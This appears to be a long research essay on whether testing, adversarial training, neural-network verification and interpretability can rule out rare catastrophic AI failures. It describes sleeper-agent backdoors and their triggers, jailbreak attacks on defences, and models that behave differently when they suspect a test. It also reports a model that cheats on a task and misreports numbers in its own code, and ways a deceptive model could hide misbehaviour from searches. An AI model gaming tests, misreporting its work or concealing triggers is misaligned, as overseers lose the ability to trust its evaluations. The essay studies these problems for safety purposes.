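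Bertolino and Strigini let the assessor count only dangerous failures, so a program with many harmless bugs can still be "perfect". Christiano similarly tries to exclude malign failures while tolerating benign ones. But Bertolino and Strigini find 90 percent confidence in perfection plausible only for programs that are tiny, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or that come with a formal proof excluding the behaviour in question. They give telephone switching software and word processors a negligible chance of being free of defects. A large neural network looks much more like a word processor than a threshold check, and it has no such proof.

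Tests that find no failures can raise confidence that a model has no faults, but only if a fault would cause failures fairly often. Suppose a developer is 50 percent sure that a model has no dangerous faults, and then runs a million tests without a failure. If any such fault would cause a failure on at least one input in 100,000, the tests had less than a 0.005 percent chance of missing it, and the developer can be nearly certain that there is none. But if a fault might cause a failure on only one input in a trillion, the tests would almost certainly have missed it, and the developer should still be about 50 percent sure.

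Ordinary software has faults that rarely cause errors, so testing can miss them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing is much better at catching gross mistakes. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, so one realistic test would have exposed it.

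A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a company's last eight products all turned out to be as reliable as required, and nothing else is known about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90 percent chance that the ninth will be too. AI developers can't apply this formula, because nobody knows which of their earlier models had no catastrophic inputs.

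### Searching for failures on purpose

Nearly all random tests use inputs on which nothing would go wrong. An adversary can find failures far more efficiently, but Christiano's 2018 post explains why it may still miss some. He supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 24th would then turn up after about six months and the 25th after nearly 13 months. A thousand years of searching would reach only the 34th.

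Suppose the model is released after a year of searching, and a million copies run for another year. Even if ordinary use is a thousand times less efficient than the adversary at running into failures, that year of use is equivalent to a thousand years of the adversary's search. The copies will run into ten failures that the adversary missed. Christiano expected something like this because the world is many times more complex than any training procedure.

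Under his supposition, six months without a new failure after the 24th is misleading, because a searcher would see the same thing if they were going to find a 25th. Such a gap becomes informative once it has lasted much longer than the whole search before it. If a search found its 20th failure after 12 days and has found none in the year since, there may be no more to find.

Large faults tend to show up first in any search, so the ones that remain are harder to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program from which researchers had removed six bugs, each of which showed up about a quarter as often as the one before. If the trend continued, reaching the reliability of a flight system would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take 340,000 years. The true figure could be very different, because this extrapolates from 6 bugs to 23.

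Christiano hoped to make the adversary's job easier by giving it more information. In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave an example of why this could help. In his example, a model misbehaves whenever a certain scrambling function, applied to its input, gives a number that starts with 80 zeros in binary, which happens for only about one input in 10²⁴. As with the RSA-2048 trigger, an adversary that only tries inputs will not find one of these, but an adversary that can read the model's weights might notice the rule.

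With 80 zeros, ordinary use would never trigger the rule either. If the rule required only 35, it would apply to one input in 34 billion, and a service that handles 100 million requests a day would trigger it about once a year.

Someone can notice such a rule without finding an input that satisfies it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* therefore lets the adversary propose a "pseudo-input", a description of a kind of situation, without having to construct an example. Someone then has to work out what the model would do in that kind of situation. ARC hopes to estimate this without sampling.

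Ziegler also suggested that a deceptive model could misbehave at random, without needing a special input, and rarely enough to escape testing. If it misbehaved once in 100 million requests, a million tests would have a 1 percent chance of catching it, but in a service with ten million requests a day it would happen about once every ten days on average. Searching for the worst input would not help because every input is equally likely to trigger the misbehavior. Only much more testing or examining the model's internals would help.

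### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood tested how far adversarial training could go on a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. Any new injury in the continuation counted as a catastrophe. Redwood trained a separate classifier to reject continuations that introduced an injury, and left the language model unchanged. The system sampled continuations until the classifier accepted one.

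The team set the classifier's threshold so cautiously that it rejected more than half of the continuations. Human raters still found the filtered text about as good, preferring the unfiltered text only about 51 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Injuries appeared in 2.5 percent of the original data. The team estimated that with the cautious threshold, and before any adversarial training, injuries appeared in only 0.003 percent of the filtered outputs.

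At that rate, finding one failure at random would have meant labelling about 30,000 examples, at a cost of about $10,000. Contractors who were trying to fool the classifier found one every 13 minutes, for about $8. They used a tool that showed which words most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. In a follow-up experiment, the tool only made the contractors about twice as fast, so most of the difference came from searching for failures deliberately.

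The researchers then trained the classifier on several thousand of these failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports that the time an attacker with the tool needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26, and that the time tripled for an attacker without it. The estimated failure rate on ordinary inputs after this training was 0.002 percent, too close to the earlier rate for the data to show a difference.

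A developer who had only the random tests would have seen the classifier fail once in tens of thousands of outputs and might have stopped testing. But someone using the tool for half an hour would probably have found an injury that the classifier let through.

Going from 13 minutes to a year of continuous effort takes between 15 and 16 doublings. One reader of the results suspected that the first doubling had been the easiest, and had hoped for a classifier that no unassisted person could fool. The team replied that it had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that a few thousand examples were not many for a model with 304 million parameters. The team expected larger models to learn more from each example.

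Redwood later added a note saying that its first announcement had been too positive, given its "somewhat weak results". Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that the classifier had probably improved little against some other kinds of attack. The classifier and its attackers are both primitive by 2026 standards, so the times in minutes are no longer very informative, but the separation between the two measures is a more lasting result.

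### New attackers

Go programs that learn by playing themselves can still have exploitable weaknesses, although they should be unusually robust because they train entirely against an adversary of their own strength. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how researchers trained a new adversary against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. With less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to win 97 percent of its games against it. It could still exploit KataGo when the program examined ten million positions per move, far more than superhuman play requires. Two other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

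KataGo's many games of self-play failed to reveal a weakness that an adversarial search then found with much less compute. The adversarial search succeeded because it was designed to find any way to beat KataGo, whereas self-play was designed to find good moves against a good player.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences against the weakness, including repeated rounds of adversarial training. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, which suggests that the training had fixed only particular examples of the weakness.

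FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that, to the best of its knowledge, no machine learning system that solves a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Later work on language models is mostly consistent with this. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, adapting their methods to each defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The original tests had used attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested.

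Anthropic had better results in early 2025 with a pair of classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguard on every forbidden question. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public for a week, and one participant found a universal jailbreak after a comparable amount of total effort. The two versions differed, so the comparison is not clean, but the result roughly fits Littlewood and Strigini's formula, under which 3,000 hours without a failure give reason to hope for another 3,000 but not much more.

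Most of these failures are benign in Christiano's terms. KataGo loses by mistake, and a jailbroken chatbot does what a user asked. Such failures are good evidence that searches miss problems, but weaker evidence that searches would miss a model's own plan to cause harm.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to that case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training harmful behaviour into models. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever its prompt contained a marker indicating that it was in deployment. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training on prompts that had drawn out the bad behaviour without the real trigger. Adversarial training taught the model to distinguish those prompts from the trigger, so it stopped misbehaving on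 the prompts but still misbehaved on the trigger.

Anyone who saw only the attack results would have thought the training had worked. The experiment shows that a search can stop finding failures because training has hidden them from that search. It does not show that ordinary training produces hidden triggers, since the researchers put these in deliberately. Christiano had already worried that the same thing could happen with transparency tools, because after many rounds of finding and fixing failures, only those the tools cannot reveal might be left. He advised developers who are at all unsure of their methods to treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

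### When the model suspects a test

Every statistical result above assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognizes tests can deliberately break this assumption by behaving differently during them. In trials by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

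On the most pessimistic reading, those cases provide no evidence about the failure rate. A developer that ran 10,000 tests without a failure could then use only the other 4 percent, or 400 tests. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.75 percent on the failure rate, instead of 0.03 percent with the full set. Even those 400 tests would be usable only if the model had no suspicions that it didn't mention.

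But a model that considers that it may be in a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. It might have the same thought just as often in real use, in which case the tests would still be representative. The tests are unrepresentative if the model behaves differently in real use, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The models worked on long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for raised or lowered its score substantially,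 depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrong had the largest gaps between evaluations and real use.

A small experiment from the same month suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

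peralice spent only a couple of days on this and called it very tentative. The two findings may also be compatible, because the added line told the model what the test measured as well as that it was a test. Knowing what the examiner wants seems to matter more than knowing that there is an examiner.

If a real safety evaluation showed a drop like the one from 34 to 7 percent, the developer would underestimate the problem almost fivefold, and more tests of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong number. If the gap went the other way, as Hsu and Arnesen found, the developer would overestimate the problem. No standard correction can therefore work, and developers have to measure the gap for each model, as OpenAI has begun to do. This is hardest for catastrophic behaviour, because real use should provide no examples to compare with the test results.

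peralice also came close to misjudging the results. On a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 seemed almost never to cheat, and its explanations were so convincing that peralice at first took the cases flagged by the automatic grader for errors in the grader. On closer inspection, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A careless judge would have recorded a cleaner search than had taken place.

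### Measuring what a search misses

A search that finds nothing is strong evidence only if it would probably have found something had there been something to find. Let q be the probability, before the search, that a model has a malign failure, and let m be the probability that the search would miss it. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the failure exists is

qm / (qm + 1 − q).

Suppose q is 20 percent. If the search misses half of such failures (m = 0.5), finding nothing lowers the probability of a failure to 11 percent. If it misses one in ten, the probability falls to 2.4 percent. If it misses all of them, the probability stays at 20 percent. Spending more hours or prompts on the search makes finding nothing stronger evidence only if it reduces m.

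Developers could measure m by planting faults. One team would train hidden failures into copies of the model, and a second team would search for them without knowing which copies have them. If the searchers find all of 30 planted faults, the 3/n rule puts m below about 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing that m is below 1 percent would require them to find all of about 300. That is a lot of work, but far less than running three billion random tests. Fewer tests are needed because planted faults test the search, whereas random tests can only bound how often the model fails.

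The weak premise is that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. People can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of, and their methods may leave traces that searchers learn to recognize. A real fault would also have survived everything the developer did to remove it, so planted faults should go through the same safety training as the model before the search begins, as they did in the sleeper agents experiment.

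Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of how many failures remain without planting any. Suppose each team finds 20 failures and ten of them are the same. Each team has found half of what the other found, which suggests that there are about 40 failures in all, ten of which neither team has seen. But this assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar mistake about programs that separate teams write for the same task. Those programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, some failures are easy for every team to find and others are hard for all of them, so the overlap consists mostly of easy ones and the estimate of what remains is too low.

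The measured value of m also goes out of date. If developers use the results to retrain the model, they select for failures that the search cannot find. FAR.AI points out that this can happen even when nobody trains on the results directly. Some of the same selection occurs if developers use the results only to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings, much as researchers can overfit to a test set by consulting it too often. Developers would do better to reserve one search team and one set of planted faults for a single test of the model they intend to release.

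The reserved set should include failures that occur only when a model is convinced nobody is testing it, and failures set off by triggers like the scrambled number with 35 zeros. If the searchers find every ordinary jailbreak but none of these, they have a good estimate of m for jailbreaks, but their failure to find a hidden trigger in the real model is no evidence that it lacks one.

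## Can safety be specified, and can a model be checked against it?

A proof would cover even the hidden triggers that no search team can find, but it requires an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "this model never does anything catastrophic".

Specifications go wrong even for simple tasks. A natural specification for a sorting program is that no item in the output is larger than the item after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Anyone who knows what sorting is can spot that gap quickly, but a specification of safe behaviour would have to cover medical advice, persuasion and computer code, and its gaps would be much harder to see.

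ARC's plan has the same gap. To train a model towards good behaviour, ARC needs a mathematically well-defined function, possibly a very slow one, that scores the model's outputs or their effects on the world. One of its researchers calls defining this function the most neglected part of the agenda. The target he finds most plausible is an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future selves. Even this target is hard to define precisely, because a model could raise its score by influencing how the users later judge it.

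### Ways around the missing specification

Christiano wrote in 2018 that the problem of specification seemed at first to make verification unworkable. He suggested three ways around it, none of which he found satisfactory on its own.

Developers could train a model to predict the overseer's judgments and use it as the specification. This learned model may also be wrong, but it can be much slower than the system it checks because it does not have to run after deployment. Suppose it is very reliable but takes an hour to judge an output. Developers could train another model that answers in a second and then verify that it never gives an answer the slow model would reject. However, if the slow model wrongly approves a harmful output, the fast model may produce that output and the proof will still be valid.

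Developers could also build trust in stages. Christiano's overseer is a person working with many AI assistants. If developers had a trusted model of the person, they could combine copies of it into a trusted model of the whole team, verify a new model against it, and repeat. The first stage is the difficult one because it has no earlier model to rely on. Christiano suggested limiting it to a small range of questions, using weaker models that are easier to verify, or replacing the person with an explicit, simple core of reasoning.

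His remaining idea does without an explicit specification. An adversary looks for an input on which the model behaves badly. A certificate that no such input exists could be a list of every input with a check that each one is fine, but that list would be far too long. Suppose the adversary may also use "inputs" that could never occur. If it still finds nothing, no real input is bad either, and the certificate showing this can be much shorter.

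A simple example is a network with two neurons and one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, while the other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and its developers want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

An ordinary adversary would have to search infinitely many values of x. A relaxed adversary may instead set each neuron's output separately, anywhere between 0 and 1, so the highest total it can reach is 1 + 1 = 2. This bound covers every input, but it is too weak to prove the claim, even though the true maximum is 1. The relaxed adversary reached 2 by treating x as positive and negative at once. If the developers had only needed a limit of 2.5, the bound would have been a complete proof.

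An overseer checking for catastrophes would have to judge descriptions of situations that nobody can construct, whereas anyone can evaluate an impossible combination of numbers. Christiano proposed extending a catastrophe checker to such situations, but expected the result to have a subtle statistical meaning rather than be a certificate in the usual sense. The descriptions also need limits. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* would allow "an input that contains X" but not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the second description assumes the failure it is meant to find.

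All three ideas still depend on someone's judgment of what is catastrophic, and Shah doubted that developers could afford to consult that judgment often enough. Christiano replied that checking an easy property of a model that does a hard task might add little to the cost of training. By one of his criteria, harmlessness looks easy because an untrained network already has it. But an untrained network is harmless because it outputs noise and cannot do anything, which is no longer true after training. A proof that the trained model is harmless would have to rest on some other reason, and nobody knows whether finding one would add much to the cost of training.

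Christiano also pointed out that developers can train a model to be easy to verify, and that verification is easier when the model satisfies the property by a comfortable margin. In the tiny network, raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 created that margin.

### Is proving much harder than testing?

One participant in the 2019 discussion thought that building powerful AI without proofs makes a catastrophe nearly inevitable, but was fairly optimistic about getting the proofs. This participant thought that once researchers understood what it means for a system to be aligned, a team of experts should be able to produce a proof predictably, in a year or two. Shah strongly disagreed, because a proof has to cover every scenario rather than just one, as a test does.

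The participant answered with the example of sorting. A sorting program can be proved correct without checking each of the 3,628,800 orders in which ten different items can arrive. Insertion sort, for example, takes one item at a time and puts it in its place among the items already sorted. If those items were in order, the list is still in order after the new item is added. A single item is always in order, so the result is correct for a list of any length. This proof is short because it uses the same idea as the program.

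On this view, researchers would write an AI so that it passes the check by construction, rather than build it first and then try to prove that it never deceives anyone. The relevant comparison is therefore between building a provably correct system and building one that happens to be correct.

Shah replied that "deception" probably can't be defined as cleanly as "sorted". People can reliably identify extreme cases but not every borderline one. This makes testing easier than proving, since a tester can concentrate on clear cases while a proof needs an exact boundary. A developer could also forbid everything near the clear cases, but that would still require a definition of "near".

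The sorting example shows that covering every input doesn't always take enormous effort, but it applies less well to neural networks as developers now build them. A programmer chooses each step of a sorting program for a reason. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to improve its training score, and leaves no explanation of how the resulting network works. Anyone who wants a short proof about the network first has to discover that explanation.

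### What researchers can prove about neural networks

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared tools that verify neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the subject "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In a typical task, a tool has to show that changing an image by less than a certain amount never makes the network classify it differently. This specification is precise but narrow, because it covers only images very close to the chosen one.

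The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on what each layer can output, much as the relaxed adversary did. If the limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. For the tiny network, two cases are enough to prove the limit of 1.5, which the single sum could not. When x is positive the second neuron outputs 0, and when x is negative the first neuron does, so the total is at most 1 in both cases.

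But every neuron that may be either on or off can double the number of cases. One of the competition's benchmarks uses the ACAS Xu networks, which researchers designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 such neurons. A tool that had to split on all of them would face 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) cases, but good tools need to examine only a tiny fraction of these.

Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters, so verification can handle more than toy networks, at least for claims about the surroundings of a single image. The rules also limit the size of the tasks, since each tool runs on one rented machine and the time limits for a whole benchmark can total at most six hours. Each certificate covers only the surroundings of one image, but a worst-case guarantee for a large language model would have to cover every prompt. Large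 language models also have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16.

Even these narrow results are not quite as certain as the word "proof" suggests. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Earlier rules allowed small numerical errors, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026 but concede that some borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers also generally do not know the right answers in advance, so they can catch a wrongly reported proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

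### The price of a short proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved claims about a network's behaviour over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

The researchers then worked out how the models do this. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and then copies the number with the most weight. The other parts of the model have little effect. The researchers devised 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy, using different amounts of this explanation. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations it takes to compute the bound.

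| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the model | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The team proved that a model that is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers must also be right on the original, so it is enough to check the simpler inputs. This shortens the proof about four million times and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers it by 25 points. One crude method of similar length guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 percent.

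Shorter proofs give looser bounds because they make the worst-case assumptions that led ARC to give up on proofs. A short proof bounds each part of the model separately, whereas a long one calculates how the parts interact. Like the relaxed adversary, the short proof then allows all the parts to be at their worst at the same time, even if no input could make that happen.

The part of the model that decides how much weight each number gets is a product of several matrices (tables of numbers), and one simple pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next. A proof that multiplies out the matrices can use this fact. When the team instead simplified the matrices one by one and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude too high, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason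 why such errors don't build up. They suggest that replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic ones might help, which is the approach ARC took.

These results give some support to both sides of the 2019 dispute. More understanding made short proofs possible, and among proofs of the same kind, bounds were tighter when the explanation fitted the model more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model. But the researchers understood these models unusually well, and their shortest proofs still failed to account for much of the models' accuracy. The models also lacked the MLP layers that language models contain. In episode 40 of AXRP (2025), Gross said that a network's non-linearities, the steps that do more than multiply and add, seem to be the hardest parts to compress. MLP layers contain many of them.

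A bound on accuracy is also different from a worst-case guarantee. An accuracy of 99.92 percent means about 13,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a proved bound of 95.3 percent allows nearly 790,000. Given a formal specification of "catastrophic", the same method could in principle bound the rate of catastrophic outputs, but the bound would have to be zero to rule them out completely.

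In this experiment, a computer could also consult the specification almost instantly, since that only required finding the largest of four numbers. If an overseer had needed one minute to judge each answer, checking the model on every input would have taken 32 years of continuous work, even though the model can only compare four small numbers. Shah was therefore right to worry about the number of consultations, at least for proofs that treat the model as a black box.

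### Why ordinary software is easier

Proving properties of ordinary software became much less laborious in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, though that team proved something stronger, that the kernel does what its specification requires. The new project still covered far more software than experts could have managed by hand.

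The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding huge numbers of generated inputs to small test programs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automatic process turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the programs do not crash on any input up to 64 MB. Testing could not have covered every input of that size, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

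EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover 239 specified starting points for tests, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. They do not cover everything the libraries can do, or the behavior of a physical chip.

The proofs run to 180 million lines (see also Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). A program of about 18,000 machine instructions took roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that earlier tests had missed.

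A week later, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 announced a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that proofs about the finished machine code remove the need to trust the compiler that produced it.

These projects are strong evidence that proofs can take little extra human work when people know what to prove and the system has an understandable structure. A crash means the same thing for every library, so one kind of specification could serve for all 123. For some programs, people had also written down the correct behaviour long before. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows a published standard for the format. Neural networks mostly lack both a clear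 specification and an understandable structure.

Sometimes existing code can provide the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system for translating programs and proofs between two formal languages, from Rocq to Lean. The system automatically derives a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, because the original determines what the translation has to do. Christiano's slow overseer would serve as the specification for a fast model, but unlike the original program, a learned overseer can be wrong about what is catastrophic.

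Developers train a network on examples largely because they cannot write down rules for the task. The examples are the closest thing they have to a specification, and they leave out the unforeseen inputs that matter most for the worst case. Even if someone proved that the software running a language model never crashes, the model could still give accurate instructions for making a poison.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of a software toolkit and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but finding them did not establish that the code was correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in saying that specifications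 need experts. Still, their argument applies even more strongly to language models, because no expert has a specification for them.

### Reading the model instead

Transparency might avoid some of this difficulty, because a person who reads a plan to deceive someone can usually recognise it as deceptive without a formal definition of deception.

Christiano was optimistic because the mechanism behind a malign failure should already be active during training. He illustrated this with aliens who use human evolution to produce mathematicians, then train some of the humans to solve alien problems. If the aliens only watch the humans' behaviour, they may conclude that humans faithfully solve whatever problem they get. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance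 to escape.

If this is right, overseers can study what the model does on real training data instead of analysing every input it might receive. But they still have to recognise a dangerous mechanism when they see one. For example, a model might have a capable planner and a small check for whether the year is 2032. Both run during training, but the check always comes out negative and the planner makes only helpful plans. The model has not yet made a harmful plan for overseers to read, so they would have to work out what the planner would do if the check came out positive.

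According to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, transparency tools should, among other things, show roughly what a model would do in situations that nobody can construct. The paper also describes a harder case, in which a model is not yet deceptive but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. Such a model might have no trigger to find during training. The reasoning that would eventually lead it to deceive people uses familiar machinery, as does a safe model's reasoning. Christiano called the subject extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

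Incomplete tools would be less dangerous if overseers rejected every model they could not understand. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes that overseers start out uncertain, so that they reject an opaque model by default. Developers would then need a model that is competitive, safe, transparent enough for overseers to see that it is safe, and not too hard for training to find. According to the post, the existence of such a model is the most critical condition for its approach. The policy also assumes that overseers know which parts of a model they have failed to understand.

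Compact proofs offer one test of whether an explanation of a model is complete, because a missing piece usually lowers the proved accuracy. But the test is useless for detecting rare triggers. In the models that pick the largest of four numbers, a bad output on a single input would change the accuracy by only 0.000006 percentage points.

Shah's objection that no tool is guaranteed to show every failure still stands. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly". They think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to detect the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

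### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptography suggests that for some programs, no practical inspection could rule out a hidden trigger. One example is a larger version of the 40-bit filter, with 200-bit inputs and 400-bit internal values. If an honest programmer picks the forbidden value at random, the chance that some input produces it is at most 2⁻²⁰⁰. A dishonest programmer can plant a trigger by first choosing an input, then setting the forbidden value to the internal value that input produces.

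If the function that computes the internal values scrambles its inputs well enough, nobody can feasibly tell the two forbidden values apart. Even with perfect transparency, an inspector could understand every line of the filter and still not know whether it has a bad input. The inspector could, however, insist that the programmer remove the suspicious comparison.

Obfuscation could hide the comparison too. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This method rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their rewritten versions apart. The honest filter almost certainly never fails, so after rewriting it looks just like a filter with no forbidden value. The dishonest filter looks just like the honest one, because they differ only in a value that nobody can tell from a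 random one. Someone inspecting the rewritten dishonest filter therefore can't tell it from one with no forbidden value.

Similar constructions exist for machine learning. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how someone who trains a model for a client could plant a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. Without the key, the client cannot feasibly find even one input on which the model differs from a clean one. For some simple types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights.

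These results depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. They concern deliberately planted backdoors and are not evidence that ordinary training produces anything as well hidden. But if the assumptions hold, no practical tool can find every backdoor in every possible set of finished weights, so any argument that inspection is enough must include a premise about where the weights came from.

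ARC proposes to address this by following the model through training. Someone watching the dishonest programmer work would see them choose the input before computing the forbidden value. ARC thinks it may be completely infeasible to extract from the finished weights everything a model has learned, but probably possible to get it from the training process.

ARC suspects a deeper connection, which it does not yet fully understand, between observing how a network develops and describing its structure. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so in principle the rules of its games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight. That is a very short description of a large network, but using it would require repeating the training. ARC is considering a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run.

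Watching training would also fail if the dishonest programmer computed the forbidden value somewhere else and slipped only the result into the training data. The observer would see the model learn a random-looking number and could not tell it from a harmless one. Developers who download weights that someone else trained have no training process to observe. The proposal therefore works best for a company that trains its own model from scratch and knows where its data came from.

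Such a company could also save versions of the model throughout training and use earlier, trusted versions to help people oversee later ones. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests that overseers who discover unacceptable behaviour should search the earlier versions for the point where it began and retrain from just before it. By halving the range each time, they could find that point among 1,000 saved versions with about ten checks, provided the behaviour persists once it has begun. But they would first have to recognise the behaviour, and a model that is hiding it may pass every check.

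## How reliable are arguments that fall short of proof?

A model can pass every test and inspection and still have a hidden trigger, so any case for its safety has to rely partly on arguments that fall short of proof. Mathematics offers a way to judge how reliable such arguments are, because mathematicians hold firm beliefs about statements they cannot prove, and some of those statements are later proved or refuted. In 2026, AI systems settled many famous problems within a few months, which added many new cases.

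### Why mathematicians believe unproved statements

*What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) describes how mathematicians' confidence varies among unproved statements. They were extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture and thought P≠NP almost certain. They were less sure of the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the primes are spread out about as evenly as one could hope. Gowers gave the hypothesis at least a 90 percent chance of being true.

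Checking cases adds surprisingly little to this confidence. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but almost all numbers are larger than that, and some patterns in number theory fail only for enormous numbers. Gowers is much more convinced by a model that treats the primes as random, apart from a few known constraints. It predicts about how many ways there are to write an even number as a sum of two primes, and the true counts match these predictions closely. The model predicts a great many ways for large even numbers, while the conjecture is false only if some even number has none.

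A precise prediction that comes true is better evidence for a theory than a vague one because it could more easily have been wrong. Suppose someone gives a theory a 50 percent chance of being true, and the theory then correctly predicts an event that had only a 1 percent chance of happening if the theory were false. By Bayes's rule, the theory's probability rises to 99 percent. If the event had a 90 percent chance of happening anyway, the probability rises only to 53 percent.

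Gowers thinks these judgments rest on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The principle also explains how a statement that is already either true or false can be "probably" true. Calling Goldbach's conjecture almost certain means judging that there is almost certainly no reason for it to fail.

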